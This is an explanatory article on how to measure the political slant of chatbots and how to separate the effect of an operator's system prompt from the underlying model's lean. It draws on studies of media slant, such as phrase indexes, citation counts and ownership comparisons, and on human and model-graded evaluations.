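# Measuring Operator-Induced Political Slant Separately from the Underlying Model's Lean

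## Where a chatbot's political lean comes from

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text of its own. Chatbots often give answers that favour one political side on topics such as taxes, abortion or policing. Researchers have measured this since the early months of ChatGPT, mostly by giving the models political questionnaires, and most of their results fall left of centre. The company that trains a model and the company that deploys it, which may be different, both influence its answers, and the measurements rarely show which is responsible for the slant. Economists met a similar problem in the press, where a slanted article can come from the owner, the newsroom or the readers' tastes, and they developed ways to tell these sources apart.

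The *developer* trains the model. The *operator* is the company or person that deploys the model in a product and writes its standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, which the model processes before the user's message. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. Truth Social, whose chatbot Truth Search relies on the search company Perplexity, is only an operator.

### Slant and bias

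*Slant* means a systematic tendency of answers to favour one political side, whether or not that side is right. The idea comes from the economics of news. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News led with US forces killing "at least 54 Iraqis". The New York Times wrote "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the hospital were civilians'. All three reports could be accurate and still leave readers with very different impressions.

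Their definition compares two reporting strategies, which are rules for turning the facts an outlet has gathered into a report. Strategy A lies to the right of strategy B if a reader who expects B but unknowingly gets A would tend to shift her beliefs to the right. They call this "bias" and note that it matches what two of them had earlier called "slant". The definition ranks outlets against each other but does not locate a centre. "Unbiased" has a clear meaning only where a report simply restates the facts, because the report can then be compared with a truthful version. No such benchmark exists where an outlet must select or summarise, and a chatbot must always select what to include when it answers a question about the death penalty in a paragraph.

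Many researchers who measure chatbots' politics avoid the word "bias" because it implies a fault that somebody should correct. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses "stance" for this reason. The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer measure "perceived slant". In Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Hall gives the example of the death penalty, where people may agree on the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most.

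### Five layers of influence

**Pretraining text.** A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, which produces the *pretrained model*. Ceron and colleagues sampled the corpora behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% leaned left or right, but among those there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the documents correlated with the stance of the models' answers at an average of 0.88. OLMo 3 leaned the same way before any assistant training as it did afterward. However, each correlation rests on only eight issues, the one for Pythia was not statistically significant, and none of them proves that the text caused the answers.

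**Assistant training.** The developer next trains the pretrained model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In OLMo 3's example conversations, Ceron and colleagues counted more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a far stronger skew than in the pretraining text. In other comparisons, however, the clearest effect of this stage is that the model's answers take sides less often. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 sentence openings to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training. The pretrained version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and an opening about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant-trained version described the healthcare proposal and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a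 benchmark built on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The direction of a model's lean can stay almost the same. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the role-play test of Khetan and Khetan (2026), *PoliticsBench*, placed Qwen at 25.7 before assistant training and 26.1 after.

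Further training can also shift a finished model's political lean. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the political stance of four models using a single graphics processor. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small Qwen model on the same 52,304 articles, taken either from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Wikipedia copy accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' arguments, while the Grokipedia copy accepted right-leaning users' arguments 1.2 points more often. Anyone, including an operator, can retrain a model whose weights are public, and deleting the system prompt will not undo the change.

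Because of these two stages, people use the term "base model" in different ways. Machine learning researchers, including Tam, usually mean the pretrained model, while people who build products often mean the released model, which includes assistant training, before an operator adds instructions. An auditor who confused the two and compared against pretrained Gemma would attribute the 19-point rise in neutral answers to the operator, when Google produced it in training. From here on, *underlying model* means the released model run without the operator's instructions, and "base model" means the same unless the text says "pretrained".

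An operator can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt in minutes. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's to tell the model to assume that some media information is biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Such instructions can strongly affect the political positions a model expresses. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a 70-item questionnaire ten times under each of twelve political personas and an unsteered baseline. The choice of persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3%.

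Those percentages come from an experiment with personas as extreme as a "Hardline Social Authoritarian", so its prompts probably varied far more than those on the market. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit that held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, and in that audit model identity accounted for over 90%. Both figures can be right because they depend on what each experiment varied, but neither gives the operator's share of the lean in an ordinary product.

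**Search and source settings.** Many chatbots look things up before answering, and the operator can choose where they look. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. One of them, Truth Search, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the question, which may be why they had so little effect on its answers.

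**The user's messages and memory.** A user can tilt an answer by how she words the question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* found the company's models near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. Elbouanani and colleagues simulated users of different politics defending the same position, and four open models accepted the left-leaning users' arguments 13.6 points more often than the right-leaning users'. Memory, the notes from past conversations that the product feeds back to the model, mixes user and operator influence because the user supplies the content and the operator decides what to store and where to insert it.

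The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Who controls it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Developer | Months, with a new training run |
| Assistant training | Developer; for open models, also the operator | Days to weeks |
| System prompt | Operator | Minutes |
| Search and source settings | Operator and its search supplier | Minutes to days |
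| Messages and memory | User, within the operator's design | With every message |

### Why one score cannot identify the cause

A *slant score* is a number that places an answer, or a set of answers, on a left-to-right scale. Suppose negative numbers mean left and a product scores −15. Its underlying model might also score −15, and the operator's instructions might have no political effect. Or the underlying model might score −40, and the instructions might push it 25 points to the right, so that the product still leans left despite the operator's effort to move it right. The user sees the same answers in both cases.

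Something like this may have happened at Gab, a right-wing social media site that advertises its model Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude, 40% for Grok and 7% for Gemini.

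Schaul adds that Arya gave a left-leaning argument "12 times more often" than a right-leaning one. This probably means 12 more answers rather than 12 times as many. Half of the 30 answers, or 15, were left-only, so a twelvefold ratio would require 1.25 right-only answers, while a difference of 12 would require 3. Arya leans left in this test on either reading, but by much less on the more likely reading.

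Brookings had found the opposite in 2025. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 agree-or-disagree statements, and the Pew Research Center's 16-question typology quiz. They asked every question three times in fresh chats and kept the most frequent reply. Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven on both axes of the Compass, and as a "faith and flag conservative", the rightmost group, on Pew's quiz. Its answers differed between repetitions on 42.5% of the questions, but they clearly leaned right overall. Gab's chief executive, quoted by Blue Square Alliance, also says Arya consistently tests on the right.

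Several differences between the tests could explain the reversal. The model may have changed in the months between them. The question format also differed. Tam argues that agree-or-disagree quizzes can create a lean by ruling out a balanced answer, but Tam has in mind a lean to the left, and Arya moved right on the quizzes. The most important difference may be how each test accessed the model. Brookings used the paid version of the product, with whatever instructions Gab gives it, while the Post connected through a programming interface and supplied its own system prompt. Both results would make sense if Gab's instructions cause much of the rightward lean and the Post's prompt replaced them. However, Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to additional training, which should still have had an effect under a different prompt. Neither test ran Arya both with and without Gab's instructions,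 so the published scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

The Post's prompt also affected the results, even though it had no political content. It gave instructions such as to write no more than 30 words, at a 9th grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reproduced the result of about 80% left-only answers for GPT-5.5, then tested changes to the prompt. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any system prompt. Claude's fell from 38% to 16.7% and then to 9.3% with the same changes. A short answer has less room for a second side, so an operator that only wants replies to fit a phone screen could add slant unintentionally. When the replication also dropped questions about fringe positions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time, but stricter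 grading still found some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers.

Grok's results show that a single placement settles little, even when the developer and operator are the same company. In the Brookings study, Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Khetan and Khetan put it slightly right of zero, by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its own answers leaned left than right. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their outputs, and that someone then intervened on particular topics. It bases this on Grok's exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights, which matched Musk's public position. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove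 it.

### What depends on the split

The source of a chatbot's lean matters to the US government because an executive order limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". If an agency finds that a product leans left because of the operator's instructions, the operator is responsible and can quickly fix them. If the lean comes from the underlying model, a new system prompt may mask it, but removing it requires retraining the model or choosing another. The agency would then need to ask the developer what text it trained the model on and who rated the answers. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the political make-up of their training data for this purpose, and Brookings recommends a more politically varied pool of raters, but neither measure would correct a slanted system prompt.

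A measurement of a fixed model version remains valid for as long as that version is in service. The operator can edit the product's instructions at any time without telling anyone, and earlier measurements of the product then no longer hold.

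## Turning answers into a slant score: phrase counts, raters and graders

An auditor who wants to compare a chatbot with and without its operator's instructions must first turn its written answers into numbers. Multiple-choice quizzes avoid this step, but people mostly ask chatbots open questions and get paragraphs in reply. Economists had the same problem with newspapers, and their best-known solution is to count the phrases a newspaper shares with each party's politicians. This method also works on chatbots' answers. Political scientists have instead asked thousands of people to judge the answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic use language models as graders.

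### Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored the news coverage of 433 US daily newspapers by comparing its language with speech in Congress. They assume that politicians choose words that help their side, so a newspaper that uses the same words will tend to move its readers the same way. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on a dead person's assets the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

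To find such phrases automatically, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. They removed very common words such as "to" and "the" and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" would count as one phrase. They then counted every two-word and three-word phrase by speaker and party.

This produced millions of phrases, most of them useless for the purpose. Some, like "yield the remainder of my time", are parliamentary formulas that newspapers almost never print, and others, like "third quarter", are too common to reveal anything about politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore kept only two-word phrases that had appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines over six years, and three-word phrases that had appeared in 5 to 1,000. They ranked the remaining phrases by a chi-square statistic, which is large when the two parties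 use a phrase at clearly different rates. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Then

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

The textbook version also multiplies this by the total number of phrases. That total is the same for every phrase of a given length, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

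The chi-square statistic improves on a simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses because it gives rare phrases little weight. If each party had spoken a million two-word phrases, "death tax" would score about 272 and "estate tax" about 92, with the multiplier restored. A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat used would score only 1, even though its ratio would be infinite.

Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. Party strategists are known to care about many of these 1,000 phrases. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to call a proposed change to Social Security "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". The first phrase is on the Republican list and the second is on the Democratic one.

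The next step connects each phrase to a position on a scale. For a member of Congress, the position y is the share of the two-party vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state in 2004, so higher numbers are further right. The frequency f is the phrase's share of all the member's uses of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line across the members:

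f = a + b·y

Here a is the expected frequency for a member whose district gave Bush no votes, and b is how much that frequency rises if the district gave him every vote. A phrase with a positive b counts as right-leaning.

For a newspaper, f is known and y is not. A 2007 draft of the paper by Gentzkow and Shapiro derives the estimate by least squares: choose the y that makes the sum of (f − a − b·y)² over all phrases as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ b(f − a − b·y) = 0, and therefore

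y = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The published version uses the same formula, which gives the Bush vote share of the district whose representative would talk most like the newspaper.

### A worked example

Suppose the list contains two partisan phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", and some others that both parties use equally. The others have b = 0 and drop out of the formula. A member from a district without Bush voters never says "death tax", and a member from a district with only Bush voters uses it for 40% of her listed phrases, so a = 0 and b = 0.4. The first member uses "estate tax" for 60% of her listed phrases and the second uses it for 20%, so a = 0.6 and b = −0.4. A chatbot uses "death tax" for 10% of its listed phrases and "estate tax" for 50%.

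| Phrase | a | b | f | b(f − a) | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death tax | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Estate tax | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Sum | | | | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The chatbot's score is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, which means its phrasing resembles that of a representative from a district where Bush won a quarter of the vote.

The two phrases give the same estimate here, which rarely happens in real text. If the chatbot used "estate tax" for only 30% of its listed phrases, that phrase alone would imply a position of 0.75. "Death tax" would still imply 0.25, and the formula would give 0.5. In general, the score is an average of the single-phrase estimates (f − a)/b, weighted by b², so the phrases whose use differs most between the parties get the most weight.

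Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the formula on members of Congress, whose true positions they knew. The estimated and true positions had a correlation of 0.61. Squaring this gives 37%, so about 63% of the variation in the scores was noise. They assumed the same was true for newspapers. Among newspapers with enough data, the scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings on a media website. The scores are accurate enough for studying hundreds of newspapers at once, but any single newspaper's score is rough. The method also needs a lot of text. The average newspaper used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in a year, while a chatbot's answer of a few paragraphs might contain only a handful.

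### When the topic looks like slant

Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped one newspaper from their analysis, the Chicago Defender, which serves Black readers and scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. "African American" made up a large share of the listed phrases it used, and in Congress that phrase strongly predicts that the speaker is liberal. A newspaper for Black readers will use the phrase often whatever its politics because of whom it writes about, so the index counted the paper's topic as slant.

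The formula allows this because a newspaper can use a phrase far more often than any politician does. Suppose "African American" has a = 0.02 and b = −0.02, and makes up 30% of a newspaper's uses of the listed phrases. Alone, it implies a position of (0.30 − 0.02) / −0.02 = −14, or a Bush vote share of minus 1,400%. If the other 999 phrases each have a b of 0.002 or −0.002 and together imply a position of 0.5, this single phrase would pull the newspaper's score down to about −0.8.

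Gentzkow and Shapiro noticed the Defender because its score was extreme, but smaller errors of the same kind are easy to miss. Their Republican list also includes "natural gas", "Tongass national forest" and "Grand Ole Opry", so a Nashville newspaper would score further to the right for covering country music.

It helps to separate what people talk about from how they talk about it. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, sorted phrases from Congress into 22 topics, such as taxes and immigration. They estimated that a listener could guess a speaker's party far better from the wording within a topic than from the topic alone. An index that compares only wording within topics would therefore probably keep most of the useful information and avoid most of the Defender's problem.

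Chatbot auditors have an advantage over economists here because they choose the questions. If every version of a chatbot answers the same questions, differences in topic mostly disappear. The operator's instructions can still change what the chatbot brings up, and sometimes that is the slant the auditor is looking for. An operator might tell its chatbot to mention crimes by immigrants whenever a user asks about immigration. Another operator, running a site for Black readers, might tell its chatbot to explain how each policy affects them. Both instructions would change the phrase counts, and an auditor would have to read the answers to tell them apart.

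### Counting sources instead of phrases

An older method measures slant by whom an outlet quotes. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) compared how often 20 US news outlets cited think tanks and policy groups with how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. They measured members' politics with scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that rates legislators' votes. The scores run from about 0 to 100, and higher scores are more liberal.

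In their model, the probability that a legislator with ADA score x cites a particular think tank is exp(a + b·x), divided by the sum of the same expression over all think tanks. Here a measures the think tank's non-political appeal, such as a reputation for good research, and b measures how much more attractive it becomes as the speaker becomes more liberal. The estimates of a and b come from legislators' citations, and the outlet's score is the x that best explains its own citations.

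For example, Groseclose and Milyo estimated b at 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the more conservative American Enterprise Institute. If these were the only two think tanks and had the same a, an outlet that cited Brookings twice as often would score ln 2 / (0.038 − 0.026), or about 58. That is slightly to the left of the average voter, whom they place at 50.1.

They counted only citations that treated a think tank as a disinterested expert, excluding any that criticised it or called it "conservative" or "liberal". They divided the coding about equally between assistants who supported Al Gore and those who supported Bush. Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average voter. The New York Times scored 73.7, Fox News' Special Report 39.7 and the Washington Times 35.4.

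Two reasonable methods, both calibrated on Congress, put the Wall Street Journal near opposite ends of the scale. Groseclose and Milyo gave it 85.1, the most liberal score of any outlet, and cite other evidence that its news pages lean left. Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2007 draft, which uses the phrase index, places it second furthest to the right of the six newspapers that both studies covered. Both measures leave out opinion pieces, so that exclusion doesn't explain the disagreement.

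Citations can also mislead, as "African American" did. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which most people consider liberal, scored 49.8, almost exactly in the centre. It had opposed a campaign finance bill, which conservatives liked to mention. One senator, Mitch McConnell, made more than an eighth of the ACLU's citations in Congress, and without them its score rises to 55.9.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2005) makes a more general objection, that news citations and floor speeches arise from different processes. A reporter may call a think tank because it employs an expert on the subject, while a senator may quote one because it agrees with her, so the two can cite different groups even if their politics are the same. The objection also applies to the phrase index, and more strongly when the text comes from a chatbot. Developers train chatbots to present several sides,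 and a chatbot that repeats each party's arguments in that party's own words will score near the middle, as will one that mixes the two vocabularies at random.

The citation method is also impractical for most chatbots. Groseclose and Milyo aimed for at least 300 citations per outlet, and chatbots rarely cite think tanks unless they search the web. When they do search, the sources they cite may have a different political lean from their answers. A citation count would have put Truth Search firmly on the right, although its quiz answers leaned left.

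### Differences that arise by chance

Economists took years to correct a statistical problem with using phrase counts to measure how differently two groups talk. An auditor makes the same kind of comparison between answers given with and without an operator's instructions.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy measure this by how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from one phrase. If Republicans use a phrase at rate r and Democrats at rate d, a listener who had no prior idea of the party should put the probability of a Republican at ρ = r / (r + d). Their measure of partisanship is the average probability that the listener gives to the correct party:

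π = ½ Σ r·ρ + ½ Σ d·(1 − ρ)

If the parties talk identically, π is 0.5. If they have no phrases in common, it is 1.

The simplest way to estimate π is to insert the observed rates. This produces errors because many of the 508,352 phrases in Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy's data occur only a few times in a session of Congress. A phrase said only once, by a Republican, looks completely Republican. If every phrase occurred exactly once, the estimate would be 1 even if the parties had identical habits of speech. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy demonstrated the error by giving speakers random party labels, which makes the true value 0.5. The simple estimate was far from 0.5, and a significant error remained even after they removed 99% of the phrases.

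They offer two corrections. The first is to judge each speaker's phrases by how everyone else uses them, so that one person's chance choices cannot both make a phrase look partisan and count as evidence of partisanship. The second, which they prefer, is to fit a full statistical model with a penalty that shrinks each phrase's party difference towards zero unless the data clearly support it.

The corrected estimates imply that a listener could correctly guess a member of Congress's party from a one-minute speech 54% of the time in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Without the correction, partisanship appears no higher today than in the past.

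If an auditor collects 200 answers with an operator's instructions and 200 without, many phrases will occur in only one set even if the instructions have no political effect. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, she can use the random-label test, shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the difference each time. The 2010 newspaper index is less vulnerable to this problem because its phrase weights come from Congress rather than the text under study. With little text, its scores become noisy but do not all shift in one direction.

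Phrase lists also go out of date. In the Congress of 2007–08, Democrats used "American people" more often than Republicans did. By 2015–16 it was one of the most Republican phrases on the list. An auditor who updates the phrase list between two measurements could therefore find a change in a chatbot's slant score even if its answers have stayed the same.

### Congressional language in chatbots

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) applied the congressional method to 20 conversational models, six pretrained ones, and two that Rozado had trained to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. He used the same chi-square formula on speeches from 2010 to 2022 and kept 1,000 two-word phrases for each party, such as "affordable care" and "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" and "tax increases" for Republicans.

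Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, which comes to 5,160 texts per model. Instead of the regression step, Rozado used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are and is zero if they are identical. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'.

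All 20 conversational models scored closer to the Democrats. The pretrained models leaned the same way, but much less. To check the method, Rozado also scored a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, which classifies outlets as left, centre or right. This is strong evidence that the method can rank news outlets, but it does not prove that the method works equally well on chatbots.

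A score of zero may not be neutral. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT favoured Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that Democrats' phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republicans' phrases, such as "fiscal year". If so, ordinary writing would score left of zero, and the models lean left by less than their scores indicate. The Democratic phrases also include "African Americans", so a model that discusses racial disparities in an answer about criminal justice scores further left whatever it concludes. Subtracting one chatbot version's score from another's would remove much of this error, because it affects both versions.

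Rozado finds that conversational models lean further left than pretrained ones, while Tam finds that assistant training makes a model take sides less often. Both can be true, because a model can refuse to choose between two policies and still describe them in one party's vocabulary. Rozado also warns that pretrained models often produce incoherent text, which could hide part of their lean.

Because any one method can mislead, Rozado added three others. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and judged whether the comments on public figures were positive or negative. The models being tested also took three political quizzes ten times each. The conversational models leaned left on every measure. The pretrained models leaned slightly left on every measure except the quizzes, which put them near the centre.

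### Asking people

People can notice sarcasm, a grudging tone or a weak argument for one side, which a phrase count misses. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without saying which model had written them. The participants compared answers in pairs and made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

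Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that people saw the answers of nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

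The researchers also tested a short instruction telling the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, and people, especially Republicans, saw less left-wing slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. This comes close to measuring an operator effect, since the same models answered with and without the instruction and the same kind of people judged both versions. The method is limited, however, because a chatbot can seem more neutral by hedging more, without presenting the other side's arguments any better.

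Perceived slant depends on who is judging. If an answer states a fact that one party dislikes, members of that party may call it slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because most of their questions concern trade-offs between values and because even many Democrats saw a lean to the left. They still caution that perception is only one criterion among several. Raters may also miss omissions. Someone who has never heard the best argument against rent control will not notice that an answer leaves it out, though comparing that answer with one that includes the argument helps.

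Human judgments are also slow and expensive to repeat, and each new version of a system prompt would need a new set. An auditor can use human raters to check a cheaper method on a sample of answers.

### Using a model as the grader

The cheaper method is usually another language model. OpenAI's test, from *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of fault:

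- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

This catches faults that a phrase list would miss, such as a chatbot matching an angry user's tone. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of it. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be higher.

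The overall score does not show which side a chatbot favours. If an operator's instructions changed a chatbot from openly preferring the left to preferring the right just as openly, the score could stay the same. To measure an operator's effect on a left-to-right scale, an auditor should therefore have the grader also record which side each faulty answer favours.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether a chatbot treats equivalent requests from the two sides equally, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might request an essay on why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other an essay on why the Republican approach is better. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the chatbot had refused either request.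 Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

Paired prompts are good at exposing double standards. If a chatbot writes three confident paragraphs for one party and one paragraph full of caveats for the other, an auditor can easily see the difference without deciding what a neutral essay would look like. But the test shows little about what the chatbot does when the user has not chosen a side. It could write excellent essays for both parties on request and still favour one when someone asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The headline percentage also doesn't show which party the chatbot favours, though an auditor can find out by recording which prompt in each pair got the better answer.

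Both tests depend on the grader's judgment. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Graders can also have their own political lean. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to classify news often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

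### How the results compare

Rozado combined his four measures to rank the 20 conversational models from least to most slanted. His results, the human judgments and Anthropic's test cover different versions of the models, so the table can only suggest where the methods disagree. The human-rater entry for Grok comes from Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a later account by Hall that includes newer models.

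| Developer | Rozado's ranking | Human raters | Anthropic's paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th, Gemini 1.5 Flash 20th | Most neutral | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% even-handed |
| xAI | Grok Beta 2nd | Most left-wing in the later account | Grok 4, 96% even-handed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 17th | Most slanted in the original study | GPT-5, 89% even-handed |

OpenAI's models do relatively badly in every column. Google's models rank last in one column and first in the other two. Google may have changed its models between versions, but the methods also measure different things, and the table doesn't show which explains the difference. Grok's results are easier to reconcile, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still sound left-wing when people ask it open questions.

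The same differences will appear when an auditor measures the effect of an operator's instructions. An instruction to say "death tax" instead of "estate tax" would change the phrase index but might leave the paired-prompt score unchanged. An instruction to refuse campaign speeches for one party would change the paired-prompt score but might not affect the phrase index. If two methods give different estimates of how far an operator has shifted a chatbot's slant, the auditor should look at which answers changed before averaging the scores.

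## How economists separate an owner's influence from other causes

Economists have tried to separate the influence of owners, journalists and readers on the news by comparing newspapers that share an owner, following broadcasters through a change of owner, and following journalists when they change employers. Each method relies on an assumption that is hard to check, and the results differ. An auditor of chatbots can avoid some of these assumptions.

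### Newspapers with the same owner

If owners impose their politics on their newspapers, two newspapers with the same owner should be more alike than two with different owners. Gentzkow and Shapiro used their phrase index to test this on 429 US dailies. They left out four national newspapers, including the New York Times, because they have no clear local market. A newspaper's slant had a correlation of 0.29 with the average slant of its owner's other newspapers, which at first sight suggests that owners matter.

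However, owners tend to buy newspapers near each other, and neighbouring places often vote alike and use the same regional expressions. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore split each newspaper's score into parts:

slant = constant + b·R + owner effect + state effect + remainder

Here R is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the newspaper's market, used as a measure of its readers' politics. The owner effect is the same for all of an owner's newspapers, and the state effect absorbs regional habits of speech. The remainder includes measurement noise. The owner and state effects can be estimated separately because many owners have newspapers in several states. The New York Times Company, for example, owned newspapers in New York City, in Sarasota, Florida, and in Spartanburg, South Carolina. If all of them scored further left than their readers' politics and their states would predict, the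 difference would be included in the company's owner effect. This assumes that nothing else makes an owner's newspapers alike.

After this adjustment, the correlation between newspapers with the same owner fell to 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. Readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant within states, and owners explained 4%. A newspaper whose owner was one standard deviation to the right of the average owner would score about 0.006 higher on the index. Having 4 percentage points more Bush voters in its market would raise a newspaper's score by slightly more than that.

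Both percentages are low partly because the index is noisy. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that noise makes up 63% of the variation in the index as a whole. If the same share applies within states, readers account for about 60% of the real variation there and owners for about 10%.

The link between a newspaper's slant and its readers' politics could also arise because conservative newspapers make their readers more conservative. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used surveys of church attendance from 1972 to 1998. Churchgoing predicts how a place votes, but a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect churchgoing. The estimated effect of readers on slant was about the same when they used only the part of the vote that churchgoing predicts. It was also about the same when they compared only newspapers with the same owner, so conservative owners buying newspapers in conservative towns doesn't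 explain it.

Local journalists might share their neighbours' politics and write accordingly, which would look like the influence of readers. Reporters in newspapers' Washington bureaus usually live there, but the slant of their stories still followed the politics of readers at home. Few newspapers have such bureaus, so this test is weaker than the others.

Newspaper owners have a financial reason to match their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, although the estimate is imprecise.

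The method can miss an owner's influence in two ways. It measures what an owner's newspapers have in common, so an owner who pushed one newspaper left and another right would appear to have no effect. It also averages a year of coverage across all topics, so an owner can influence the few stories that affect its business without changing a newspaper's overall score. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research finding that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably.

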